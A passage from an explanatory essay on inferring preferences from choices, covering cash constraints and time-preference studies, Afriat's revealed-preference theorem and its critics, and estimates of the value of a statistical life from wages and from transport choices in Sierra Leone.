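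This depends mainly on the risk being too small to make adjusting worthwhile. If the tenant lost $800 a month, she would have nothing left after rent and have to move somewhere cheaper, so part of the loss would fall on housing. A large enough win would let her move somewhere better, which can make a long shot attractive for much the same reason as in the roof example. She might therefore both insure her phone and buy a lottery ticket. Chetty and Szeidl's evidence on how households adjust their spending after a job loss is consistent with the model.

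### Impatience or a shortage of cash

To measure patience, researchers often offer people a choice between money now and a different amount later. Someone who takes a small early payment over a much larger late one seems to care little about the future. This reading assumes narrow bracketing, meaning that people answer as though the rest of their finances did not exist. An observer could misread the low offers for stoves in Nairobi in the same way.

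Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, give an example in which people do take their finances into account. Two people each earn 3 today and 3 tomorrow, have logarithmic utility and can save or borrow without interest. One cares equally about both days and spends 3 on each. The other gives tomorrow half the weight and spends 4 today and 2 tomorrow. If a researcher offers them a choice between small payments on different days, both will take the larger one, since they can move the money to the other day for free. Their answers are identical although one is far less patient. Andreoni, Gravert and colleagues (2018), in *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, note that answers from people who reason this way reveal only the interest rates they face.

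Borrowing usually gets more expensive for poor households as they run out of money, so their choices between money now and money later should look more impatient after a bad week and more patient after a good one. Dean and Sautmann tested this in Bamako, Mali, in 2012, with 1,013 households that had young children and no savings account or salaried job. In three consecutive weeks, surveyors asked the head of each household to choose between 300 CFA francs (about 60 cents) in a week's time and amounts from 50 to 400 francs today. They paid out one of the choices at random and recorded what the household had earned and spent.

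On average, these people valued a franc today as much as 4.7 francs a week later. Within the same household, an extra $100 from sources it could not easily control, such as rent or loan repayments it received, lowered this ratio by 0.41. An illness, theft or similar mishap raised it by 0.28. The ratio also fell in weeks when households saved more or drew less on their savings.

These changes are small beside the average of 4.7, especially since $100 was about three times the median household's weekly income. Money troubles changed people's answers, but the weekly changes don't explain why people looked so impatient in the first place. The average was so high partly because 238 people always took the early payment. Dean and Sautmann suggest that these people may have been unable to borrow or may not have engaged with the question. More generally, people may have doubted that the surveyors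 would come back. At the other extreme, at least 7 per cent each week preferred 300 francs in a week to 350 today, as someone with no safe place to keep money might.

Impatience could also cause the money troubles. Cassidy (2018), in *Are the poor so present-biased?*, notes that impatient people may fail to save or insure themselves and so suffer more from mishaps. To rule this out, Cassidy randomly varied the timing of a payment to 525 women in rural Pakistan who had borrowed from a microfinance organisation. Each was due a fee of 1,000 rupees (about $10), roughly a day's income for her household. About half received it at once, and the others learned they would get it in two weeks.

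Cassidy counted a woman as present-biased if she demanded more to wait from today until two weeks later than to wait from two weeks until four. Among women who got the fee at once, 23 per cent were present-biased by this measure. Having to wait for the fee raised the share by 7 percentage points, as we would expect if the women thought they would be less short of cash in two weeks. The evidence is not strong, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8 per cent of the time.

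A second test went partly against the prediction. Cassidy interviewed people in some villages before the wheat harvest and in others after it began, expecting more present bias beforehand because money was on its way. Instead, many more of the women interviewed before the harvest were future-biased, meaning they were more willing to wait now than later. Cassidy suggests that they may have put off payments as precautionary saving, because they didn't know how good the harvest would be. They may also have expected hiding money from their relatives to be easier afterwards.

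If people seem impatient because they are short of cash, the shortage should affect their choices about money more than their other choices. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday looked more present-biased when choosing between sums of money, but not when choosing when to do tedious work. A real change in patience should have affected both kinds of choice.

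*Intertemporal choice bracketing and the measurement of time preferences* (Alem, Loeser and Mahajan, 2024) describes a later test with a much larger sum. The researchers gave 150 of 349 people in Nairobi $80 each, about 12 weeks of their reported income. Over the next six weeks, those who had received the money chose the later payment in about 43 per cent of decisions, against 33 per cent for the others. The gift is unlikely to have changed how much they cared about the future, so narrow bracketing can't fully explain their choices.

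But people did not simply compare the payments with their other opportunities either. The researchers also offered participants a savings account that used the same mobile-money service and paid out at the end of the study, so making a deposit was the same trade as choosing a later payment. Of the participants who preferred 200 shillings today to 600 at the end, 17 per cent still made a deposit, at a far lower return than the one they had turned down. Of those who would give up 200 shillings today for 180 at the end, 74 per cent deposited nothing.

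The gift raised the share of later payments chosen by 16 percentage points among people with above-average incomes for the group and by 4 points among the rest, though the difference between these effects is uncertain. The poorer participants seem to have answered with less regard to their finances, and those among them who chose later payments more often also saved more. Alem and colleagues therefore defend using such choices as a rough guide to who is more patient, which is a weaker claim than saying that the choices reveal anyone's actual discount rate.

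Kansikas, Mani and Niehaus (2023), in *Customized Cash Transfers*, asked low-income households in rural Kenya how they wanted to receive aid. Most preferred large instalments, and some wanted to receive the money later. Modest delays raised incomes a year and a half afterwards. But whether people asked for a delay depended partly on small changes in how much cash they had when they decided. If a programme treated a choice made during a temporary cash shortage as a preference for quick money, it could leave people worse off long after the shortage ended.

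### Ninety-nine days of dull work

An observer can also make the reverse error of mistaking a means for an end. The man with the bad knee keeps $100 because he might need a doctor, but an observer could conclude that he enjoys having the money for its own sake. AI researchers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour.

One example from that field is a person who does 99 days of dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if a slight error about the plan makes it get two days wrong, its accuracy is 98 per cent. Anyone choosing between the models by accuracy would then pick the first, which is wrong about the person's values.

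Counting correct days is a crude test. A fairer one might compare the probability each model assigns to the whole record. If the dull-work model assigns work a 99 per cent probability every day, it gives the full record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.37 per cent. A model that accounts for the goal and assigns 95 per cent to each day's actual behaviour scores higher, at 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.59 per cent. At 94 per cent a day, it scores lower, at 0.21 per cent. The fairer test helps the correct model, but that model must still be quite precise to score higher.

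Finer detail might also help, since someone working towards a goal will probably work differently from someone who enjoys the work. But a model that captures the structure of something does not always predict it best. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet for a long time language models that treated text as a string of words predicted the next word better than models built on those trees.

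The mistake becomes obvious when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, the person will take it, but the dull-work model predicts another 50 days of work. An assistant that relied on this model might look for more dull work to offer.

Short records of many people make the problem worse. Suppose an observer sees 10,000 people for one day each, all at different stages of such plans. About 9,900 are doing dull work and 100 are reaching their goal. The observer would see the same thing if 99 per cent of people loved dull work and the other 1 per cent loved whatever happens on day 100. Nothing in the data connects the work to the goal, and watching a million people for one day each would not help. Week-long records are only slightly better. Even if everyone starts a new plan as soon as they finish the last, only 7 per cent of those records include the day someone reaches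 a goal.

Opinion polls have a similar weakness when they question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to that candidate, or 6 per cent may have switched to them and 4 per cent away. Pollsters would have to question the same voters each time to find out which happened.

Some websites follow the same people for years, but they record only what happens online. A student may spend most evenings reading course notes and encyclopaedia articles about organic chemistry, then pass an exam on paper and get an internship because of it. The website has a long record of the reading but may have none of the exam or internship, so an analyst using its data could easily conclude that the student reads about organic chemistry for fun.

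## What revealed preference theory can and cannot establish

The student who reads about organic chemistry every evening would look perfectly consistent to the website. Economists who study revealed preference formally test for consistency. They have worked out when a record of purchases fits some stable set of preferences, and what an observer must know before testing this.

### Samuelson's axiom and Afriat's theorem

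Samuelson hoped to explain demand without utility, which nobody could measure. He relied on a condition that economists now call the weak axiom. Someone who buys basket A when they could have afforded a different basket B should never buy B when they can afford A.

Suppose a shopper buys only rice and beans. In the first week, rice costs $1 a kilogram and beans $2, and she spends $10 on 2 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans. In the second week the prices swap, and she spends $10 on 4 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so each choice implies that she prefers the basket she bought to the other one. If she always wants more food, no utility function can explain both choices.

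With two goods, comparing baskets in pairs is enough to test whether a shopper's choices are consistent. With three or more, a shopper could pass every such comparison and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys tests based on a stronger condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. A chosen basket counts as preferred to another if the other would have cost no more at the time, and as strictly preferred if the other would have cost less. The axiom forbids any cycle of these preferences that includes a strict one.

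People who maximise a utility function, and always want more, clearly satisfy this axiom. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is much less obvious. If a record of purchases contains no such cycle, some utility function explains all of them. His theorem gives each purchase t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$$

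Here xₜ is the basket bought at time t, pₜ is the list of prices at that time, and λₜ is the shadow price of the shopper's budget. The last term is how much more basket s would have cost than basket t at prices pₜ. A computer can quickly check whether suitable numbers exist.

Suppose the shopper had instead bought 6 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans for $10 in the first week, and 2 kg of rice and 3 kg of beans for $7 in the second. The second basket would have cost $8 in the first week, so she prefers the first. The first would have cost $14 in the second week, twice what she spent, so there is no cycle. Setting u₁ = 2, u₂ = 0 and both shadow prices to 1 satisfies the inequalities. With r kilograms of rice and b of beans, Afriat's method then gives the utility function

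$$U(r, b) = \min(r + 2b - 8,\; 2r + b - 7)$$

It scores the first basket 2 and the second 0. She could not have bought a higher-scoring basket for the same money in either week.

Afriat's theorem depends on assuming that people always want a little more of something. Without this assumption, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a person who is indifferent between all baskets could have made any purchases at all. Afriat's method never produces a utility function with increasing returns, so purchases at fixed prices per unit can't prove that someone's utility has increasing returns.

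### What the observer must already know

The test compares each basket only with baskets that cost no more. It therefore avoids the car study's mistake of treating options people couldn't afford as options they rejected.

But money is not the only limit on what people can buy. Suppose the first shopper wants as much food as possible and doesn't care whether it is rice or beans. In the first week, the shop had only 2 kg of rice left, so she bought it and spent her other $8 on 4 kg of beans. In the second week, it had only 2 kg of beans, so she bought those and spent her other $8 on 4 kg of rice. She did as well as she could both times, but an economist who knew only the prices and her purchases would find a contradiction.

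Economists often measure how serious such contradictions are with a method that Afriat proposed in 1973. They shrink the budgets in their calculations until the contradictions disappear. This shopper's budgets would have to shrink to 80 per cent of their original size. Economists would usually take this to mean that she wasted up to a fifth of her money, even though she wasted none.

A consistent record of choices can be just as misleading. If prices stay the same and a person's budget grows every year, their purchases can't contradict each other as long as they spend everything, because they could never have afforded a later year's basket in an earlier year. They will pass a consistency test whatever their preferences, even if they choose at random.

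Experimenters can avoid these problems by setting the budgets themselves. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) did this with children and university students. Choices became more consistent between the ages of about 7 and 11, and the older children were about as consistent as the students. Everyday purchases are harder to test for consistency. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, notes that people enjoy variety, so two different choices from the same menu may not conflict. People's tastes may also change between purchases.

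### Goods that people can only buy whole

Afriat's theorem assumes that shoppers can buy any quantity of anything. *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space* (Polisson and Quah, 2012) shows what can go wrong when they can't. In an example adapted from the paper, a shopper buys pots and bowls.

| | Price of a pot | Price of a bowl | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
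|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | $4 | $3 | One pot and two bowls | $10 | $8 |
| Second day | $5 | $2 | Two pots | $10 | $9 |

If she likes both baskets equally, neither choice was a mistake, even though she seems to contradict herself by paying more each day for one basket than the other would have cost. The cheaper basket would have left her with $2 on the first day and $1 on the second, too little for another bowl.

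Some cycles have no such innocent explanation. In another of Polisson and Quah's examples, pots and bowls cost $3 each on the first day, while on the second a pot costs $6 and a bowl $2. The shopper again buys one pot and two bowls on the first day and two pots on the second. Her two pots cost $12, which would also have bought one pot and three bowls. Her choice implies that she likes two pots at least as much as one pot and three bowls, and therefore more than one pot and two bowls. Yet on the first day she paid $9 for one pot and two bowls when she could have bought two pots for $6.

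Polisson and Quah repair the test by supposing that the shopper also buys something divisible, such as electricity. In the example with the table, she could then have bought the cheaper basket each day and spent the change on electricity, so buying the more expensive one would have been a waste if she liked both equally. They prove that anyone who always wants more of some divisible good will satisfy the generalised axiom, provided that their ranking of pots and bowls doesn't depend on what else they buy. The economist doesn't need to know how much electricity the shopper uses.

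This repair works for most households, but it may fail for Robert. Suppose he has $5 million to spend on one of two programmes that would each save ten people. One costs $4 million and the other $5 million, and nothing else on his list costs less than $4 million. He doesn't care about leftover money, so he has no reason to choose the cheaper one. If the prices swap the next year, he might choose the more expensive programme both times and fail the test, even though the cheaper one would have saved no more people.

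Robert's choices among options A, B and C pass the test. He seemed to change his mind about A as his budget grew, but his choices contain no cycle when we compare whole baskets. They still give only bounds on how much weight he gives to A's patients.

### Choosing without preferring

Passing the test also doesn't mean that someone prefers what they chose in the ordinary sense of the word. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen discussed the old story of a donkey that starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. If the donkey had picked one to avoid starving, an observer would have concluded that it considered that haystack at least as good as the other, even though it might have been unable to compare them.

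In *Rational Fools*, Sen argues that revealed preference theory presumes too little, because we can also learn about preferences without observing choices, such as by asking people, and too much, because people consider more than their own welfare when they choose. For example, someone may join a boycott knowing that it will leave them worse off. An economist can still say that this person prefers to boycott, but would be wrong to assume that they benefit from it.

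In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) defends a broader definition of a preference as a person's overall comparison of two options, including any moral reasons they consider relevant. Under this definition, a boycotter can truly prefer to go without a product. This answers the objection about preferences, but Sen's warning about welfare still applies, even with better information about budgets.

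Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, questions the idea of consistency itself. In his best-known example, a guest politely leaves the only apple in a bowl but takes one when there are two. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which breaks the weak axiom. Yet the guest is behaving sensibly, because taking the last apple is ruder than taking one of two.

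Economists can fix this by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options. But if they can always divide options this way, they can explain away any contradiction. If someone chose tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, they could say that Monday's drinks and Tuesday's drinks were different options. So they have to decide which differences matter before running the test. Sen concludes that we can't judge consistency without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

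Limited options can create the same problem. A guest who leaves the last apple may be just as hungry as one who takes an apple from a full bowl. An observer can allow for this only if they know what was in the bowl and understand the guest's manners.

### Choices that depend on beliefs

Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her, even though that life was available to him. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon revealed preference. Their theories need to be testable, but he argues that testable theories can still mention what people believe or want.

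Suppose Ann and Bob play a game in which Ann can take $10 or let Bob divide $40 between them, and Bob can either keep everything or give her half. If Ann takes the $10, this doesn't show that she prefers $10 to $20, because she probably expected Bob to keep all the money. Bob then never makes a choice, so his behaviour doesn't reveal whether he would have shared the money.

Some mistaken beliefs act like a constraint that the observer has missed. The shopper who noticed only the flashy peanuts could not choose the others, and Romeo, believing Juliet was dead, saw no way to live with her. An observer could correct for this by inferring people's values from the options they believed they had, but would have to find out what those options were.

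The difficulty is broader when beliefs concern probabilities. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* gives the example of a person who, after seeing a coin land heads six times in a row, asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, the person asks for the opposite. An observer who knows about the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, can conclude that the person prefers blueberries, but one who thinks the person just enjoys betting on a change in the coin cannot tell which berry they prefer. AI researchers have since proved more generally that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors.

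Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's choices between bets meet certain conditions, an observer can work out that person's probabilities and utilities. But the method assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. If a farmer would rather win $100 in a drought than in a good year, a bet on drought may reflect the farmer's need for money as much as how likely the farmer thinks a drought is. A shortage of money can therefore mislead an observer about people's beliefs as well as their values.

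### Wants that adjust to what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that a lack of options can change a person's values as well as lead an observer to misread them. The fox in the fable, for example, decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive and distinguished them from a deliberate decision to want less. Even an observer who knows exactly what the fox can reach will find that it doesn't want the grapes.

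The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their living conditions unhealthy. Afterwards, they began to ask the local government for clean water and electricity. An observer could have inferred little from their earlier silence about what they would value once they knew more and had better prospects.

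Asking people directly may not help. Sen reports a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which about 48 per cent of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. He doubts that the widows were so much healthier; they may have learned to expect less.

Removing the constraint can help distinguish a want that the constraint hid from one that has changed. The loans in Nairobi, for example, showed that many households had wanted the stove more than their offers without credit suggested. If someone still refuses an option once the constraint is gone, they may have adapted to living without it or may never have wanted it.

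Critics also worry that outsiders will call a preference adaptive whenever they disapprove of it. In 2002 the philosopher Uma Narayan discussed women in a secluded community in Delhi who wore the veil. She argued that they knew its drawbacks, but that refusing would have meant losing more, including their standing in the community and their prospects of marriage. On this account, their values had not adapted, and an observer who thought they had would have overlooked how few good options the women had.

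### Replies from economists

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (not the Pesendorfer of the car study) defended a strict version of revealed preference in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argue that economics is about choices, and that evidence about what happens in people's minds can neither support nor refute its models. They say that in standard economics, an option is better for someone's welfare if that person would choose it. If a preference only summarises behaviour, Sen and Hausman cannot object that it misdescribes the mind.

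But their definition makes the theory much less useful to anyone who wants to know what people value. With it, an observer could say that Robert's purchases fit a price of $500,000 per life, but not whether he cares about money. Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2016) argue that economists should treat preferences as real mental states, and that this fits scientific practice better. This matters for Robert because his motives determine what he will do when his budget changes.

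In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed another way to judge what is good for people from their choices alone, even when those choices conflict. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person if that person never chooses y when x is also available, however the options are presented. They also allow economists to exclude choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left and step in front of a car coming from the right, but this doesn't mean they want to be hit.

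Suppose a woman always prefers a mug to $3 and always prefers $9 to the mug. Between those amounts, her choice depends on whether she already has the mug. Bernheim and Rangel's rule then gives a range of $3 to $9 for the mug's value to her. An economist could narrow the range by showing that some of her choices were mistakes, but must otherwise accept the whole range.

Their rule still depends on knowing what was available. If an economist wrongly assumes that a family without a stove could have bought one, the rule will rank going without it as better for them.

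In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden questioned the project of correcting mistakes, arguing that many behavioural economists imagine a rational agent inside each person, with stable preferences that faulty psychology hides. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with full information and perfect reasoning, the customer might feel more like eating whichever they saw first. There would then be no hidden preference between cake and fruit for an economist to recover.

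Hausman replied that we can correct people's mistakes without imagining an agent inside them. If someone orders a dish without knowing it contains nuts, we can work out what they would have ordered if they had known. This seems right for simple errors of fact, but it doesn't settle the cafeteria case, where the customer has no false belief to correct. Infante and colleagues' objection also has less force against corrections for a limited budget. When researchers lend a household money for a stove, they can see whether the household buys one without guessing what a more rational household would want.

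### How much a consistent record leaves open

Even someone with stable preferences, true beliefs and a known budget leaves the observer with many possible utility functions. Take the shopper who bought 6 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans, then 2 kg of rice and 3 kg of beans. Raising u₁ from 2 to 5 also satisfies Afriat's inequalities and gives a second function:

$$U(r, b) = \min(r + 2b - 5,\; 2r + b - 7)$$

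Both functions explain everything she bought, but they disagree about baskets she didn't buy.

| Basket | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 6 kg of rice and 2 kg of beans (bought in week 1) | 2 | 5 |
| 2 kg of rice and 3 kg of beans (bought in week 2) | 0 | 0 |
| 8 kg of rice | 0 | 3 |
| 2 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans | 1 | 1 |

She prefers the last basket to 8 kg of rice under the first function, but prefers the rice under the second.

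More purchases at different prices would rule out some of these functions. In 1978 Andreu Mas-Colell showed that, under certain conditions, enough purchases will narrow the possibilities down to a single ranking of all baskets. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one basket is than another, because any rescaling of utility that keeps the order fits the same purchases.

By Afriat's inequalities, the first basket's utility exceeds the second's by at least 2λ₁ and at most 7λ₂, where the shadow prices λ₁ and λ₂ are the utility of an extra dollar in each week. If a dollar mattered equally to the shopper in both weeks, the first basket was worth between $2 and $7 more to her than the second. But she spent less in the second week, and if that was because she was short of money, each dollar may have mattered more to her then. We can't tell from her purchases how much more, so in first-week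 dollars the difference is at least $2 and has no upper limit.

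## The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life (VSL), one of the most influential figures that economists infer from choices, also depends on how much an extra dollar matters to people. It is the rate at which they trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. On average, one of them would otherwise die, and together they would pay $10 million to prevent it, so their VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's $1,000 by the 1 in 10,000 risk gives the same figure.

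The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay for a little more safety. None of them would accept it in exchange for certain death, and few could pay it to save their own lives.

### A fraction with money at the bottom

Suppose a person has w dollars and will die this year with probability p. Let u_a(w) be the utility of having w dollars and living, and u_d(w) the utility of having w dollars and dying, which may include the comfort of leaving money to a family. The person's expected utility is

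$$EU = (1-p)\,u_a(w) + p\,u_d(w)$$

A small increase in risk, dp, lowers expected utility by the gap between living and dying times dp. A little extra money, dw, raises it by the expected marginal utility of money times dw. The person is no better or worse off when the two cancel out, which gives

$$VSL = \frac{dw}{dp} = \frac{u_a(w) - u_d(w)}{(1-p)\,u_a'(w) + p\,u_d'(w)}$$

Willingness to pay (WTP) for something small is its value to the person divided by their marginal utility of money, which is how much an extra dollar matters to them. The value of a statistical life has the same form, where the value being divided is how much better it is for the person to live than to die.

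With logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of money is 1/w, where w is the amount a person has to spend. If the risk of death, p, is tiny and money is no use to the person after death, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is roughly w times the gap in utility between living and dying. A woman with $50,000 to spend this year and a gap of 200 has a VSL of $10 million. If she had $100,000 and the same gap, her VSL would be $20 million. Another woman with the same gap but $1,000 to spend has a VSL of only $200,000, although she would lose as much by dying.

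The gap itself probably grows with income, because a richer life contains more to enjoy. If the first woman's spending doubled in each of the 40 years she expects to live, logarithmic utility would add 40 × 0.69, or about 28, to her gap of 200. Her VSL would rise from $10 million to about $22.8 million. So some of the difference in VSL between rich and poor may reflect what they would lose by dying, but in this example most of it comes from the lower marginal utility of money.

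The formula holds only for small risks, because nobody can pay more than they have. The woman with $50,000 would pay $43,233 to remove a 1 in 100 risk of death, which is only $4.3 million per expected death. She would need to be paid about $327,000 to accept the same risk, which is $32.7 million per expected death.

### Extra pay for dangerous work

Economists usually estimate the VSL from wages. If dangerous jobs pay more than safe ones that are otherwise alike, the difference shows what workers accept as payment for the danger. Researchers collect the pay of many workers and the death rates in their jobs, and fit an equation such as

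$$w_i = a + b\,p_i + c\,X_i + e_i$$

where wᵢ is worker i's yearly pay, pᵢ is the yearly risk of death in the job, Xᵢ stands for things like education and experience, and eᵢ is everything the researchers couldn't measure. The estimate of b is the VSL. If an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 goes with $1,000 more a year, b is $10 million.

In 1976 Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen used this method on men in unusually dangerous occupations, with a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year, and estimated the value of a statistical life at roughly $200,000 in 1967 dollars. W. Kip Viscusi later found higher values among workers in more ordinary jobs. He suggested that people who take the most dangerous jobs mind danger less than others. These workers may also need the money more.

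Rosen's theory explains why b should equal anyone's VSL. A worker who can choose from a continuous range of jobs, with pay rising alongside risk, will keep moving to riskier jobs until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra risk. At that point, the slope of the wage curve equals the worker's VSL. But different workers stop at different points. Suppose a cautious worker earns $40,000 with a risk of 1 in 10,000, and a bolder one earns $42,000 with a risk of 5 in 10,000. The line between them has a slope of $5 million, which is neither worker's VSL if the cautious worker's is $10 million and the bolder one's is $2 million. She would need $44,000 to take the riskier job, and he would have taken it for $40,800.

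Workers choose among a limited number of jobs and have to take each one whole, so they can't combine a quarry's pay with a warehouse's safety. Suppose the quarry pays $3,000 a year more and carries an extra risk of 2 in 10,000. A man who takes the quarry job seems to have a VSL of at most $15 million. But the quarry is also near his children's school, which is worth $2,000 a year to him, so his choice shows only that his VSL is at most $25 million. As with the baker's oven, accepting or refusing a job gives only a bound, and the bound is wrong if the researcher leaves out part of what the job offers.

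Workers may also have few combinations of pay and risk to choose from. Suppose a man's only job offer pays $30,000 a year with a 3 in 10,000 annual risk of death, while an employer who turned him down pays $35,000 with a risk of 1 in 10,000. A researcher who assumes he could have had either job will infer that he gave up $5,000 a year to take on more risk, implying a VSL of minus $25 million. In a large sample, cases like his lower the average unnoticed.

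Differences in skill have a similar effect. An electrician who could earn $60,000 on high-voltage lines takes a safer job at $57,000, and a labourer takes $40,000 on a roof over $38,000 in a warehouse. Both demand extra pay for danger. A researcher who can't see the difference in skill sees only that the person in the dangerous job earns $17,000 less.

Following the same worker from one job to the next removes this problem, since the electrician's skill stays the same. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti, 2023) reviews the history of these estimates and the persistent doubts about their credibility. Studies that followed workers over time reduced the bias from unmeasured skill, but they also made researchers more aware of other biases, including one that comes from the reasons people change jobs. If the roofer finally gets an offer from a large firm that pays $43,000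 and is safer, his record shows pay rising as danger falls. He was lucky to get the offer, so we can learn little from the move about how he weighs money against risk. Using records of formal jobs in Brazil, Lavetti and Ian Schmutte found that common ways of correcting for skill can greatly amplify the bias from job changes.

Some critics doubt that most workers receive any extra pay for danger. The economist Peter Dorman and a colleague reported in 1998 that, after allowing for differences between industries, many non-union American workers in dangerous jobs earned less than similar workers in safe ones. The dispute continues in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), in which a blogger who finds Dorman convincing, but accepts that he may be wrong, objects to a news article that presented only the standard view. If Dorman is right, we can't infer from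 wage data that these workers place little value on their lives, because they may never have had the chance to accept more danger for pay they considered sufficient.

Defenders of the method reply that better data have narrowed the range. In 2012 Thomas Kniesner, Viscusi and two colleagues noted that published estimates ran from about zero to almost $30 million. They followed American workers over time, used more accurate death rates and put the VSL between $4 million and $10 million, a much narrower range, though the top is still two and a half times the bottom.

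### Four ways across the water

Travellers can also reveal a VSL when they choose between safer and faster ways to make the same journey. Sierra Leone's international airport lies across a wide estuary from the capital, Freetown, with no bridge between them. For *Transportation Choices and the Value of Statistical Life*, León and Miguel (2013) interviewed 561 people travelling to or from the airport in August and September 2012. They recorded how each person was crossing and asked about earlier trips, which gave them 1,793 choices among up to four kinds of transport.

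The setting avoids some of the trouble with wages. Sierra Leoneans who want to fly abroad have to cross somehow, so the sample doesn't consist of people who sought out danger. The menu also changed over the years, as the water taxi started up, the hovercraft broke down and the helicopter stopped flying, so the researchers could sometimes see what a person chose when their favourite was missing. León and Miguel write the utility of option j to traveller i as

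$$U_{ij} = (1 - p_j)\,v_i - (c_j + w_i t_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here pⱼ is the chance of dying on the trip, vᵢ is the value of arriving safely, cⱼ is the fare, wᵢ is the traveller's hourly wage, tⱼ is the travel time and εᵢⱼ is a random term. This is the noisy-choice model again. Dividing the estimated weight on safety by the estimated weight on cost gives the VSL.

The first four columns below use the researchers' figures for fares, times and accidents, with the upper fares for the ferry and helicopter. The last two columns add the value of the traveller's time at $29 an hour (about the average wage of the African travellers) and at $48 an hour (about the average wage of the others).

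| Option | Fare | Minutes | Deaths per 100,000 trips | Full cost at $29 an hour | Full cost at $48 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | $2 | 100 | 4.43 | $50 | $82 |
| Water taxi | $40 | 35 | 2.55 | $57 | $68 |
| Hovercraft | $40 | 28 | 3.88 | $54 | $62 |
| Helicopter | $80 | 12 | 18.41 | $86 | $90 |

In León and Miguel's preferred model, which lets tastes vary from person to person, the average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The size of the gap also depended heavily on the model. In the simplest one, the figures were $320,000 and $2.6 million, an eightfold difference. Allowing for comfort, noise and crowding raised them to $778,000 and almost $3 million, and the range of uncertainty around the second figure ran from well below zero to more than $10 million.

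The short menu explains some of this instability. A traveller on $29 an hour pays about $6.60 more in time and money for the water taxi than for the ferry, and avoids 1.88 deaths per 100,000 trips. Leaving aside comfort and random error, choosing the water taxi implies a VSL above about $350,000, and choosing the ferry implies a lower one. No other option on the menu narrows that range. For someone on $48 an hour, the ferry is more dangerous and costs more in time and money, so choosing the water taxi over it doesn't reveal how much they value safety.

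The menu also has no option safer than the water taxi, so a traveller who would gladly pay $500 for a safer crossing has no way to show it. For anyone whose time is worth less than about $200 an hour, every VSL above roughly $2 million leads to the same choice. American regulators were using a VSL of $9.1 million for 2012, and researchers could infer a value that high from these choices only through the pattern of random errors that the model assumes.

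These cut-offs depend on the assumed value of an hour. León and Miguel use the full wage, whereas the study of springs in Kenya put the value of time at only 7 per cent of the farm wage. If travellers who earn $29 an hour value their time at half their wage, the cut-off between ferry and water taxi rises from $350,000 to about $1.2 million.

The travellers' beliefs matter even more. When the researchers asked travellers to rank the options by safety, 63 per cent put the ferry first and only 7 per cent the water taxi. According to the accident records, the water taxi was the safest and the ferry the second most dangerous. Many people who took the ferry probably thought they were choosing the safest way across, and 84 per cent of ferry passengers gave safety as a reason. But the model treats them as having accepted extra danger to save money.

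León and Miguel argue that travellers were fairly well informed, since 65 per cent correctly ranked the helicopter as the most dangerous. They also found no significant difference between Sierra Leoneans, who should know more about local accidents, and other Africans. That comparison would not reveal a mistake that both groups shared. The travellers' mistake is also understandable, because the water taxi's record is based on a single accident with five deaths, and one more like it would have made the water taxi look more dangerous than the ferry.

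The study shows most clearly how income enters the estimate. The African travellers responded to differences in safety about as much as the others did, but they responded more strongly to cost, so the two groups differed in the denominator of the VSL formula. When León and Miguel allowed the effect of cost to vary with a traveller's wage, the difference in cost sensitivity between the groups shrank by 90 per cent. Life expectancy explained much less, as did fatalism, which some scholars had proposed as an explanation for low spending on health in Africa. This comparison assumes that both groups chose with equal care, since the model can estimate only β times each weight.

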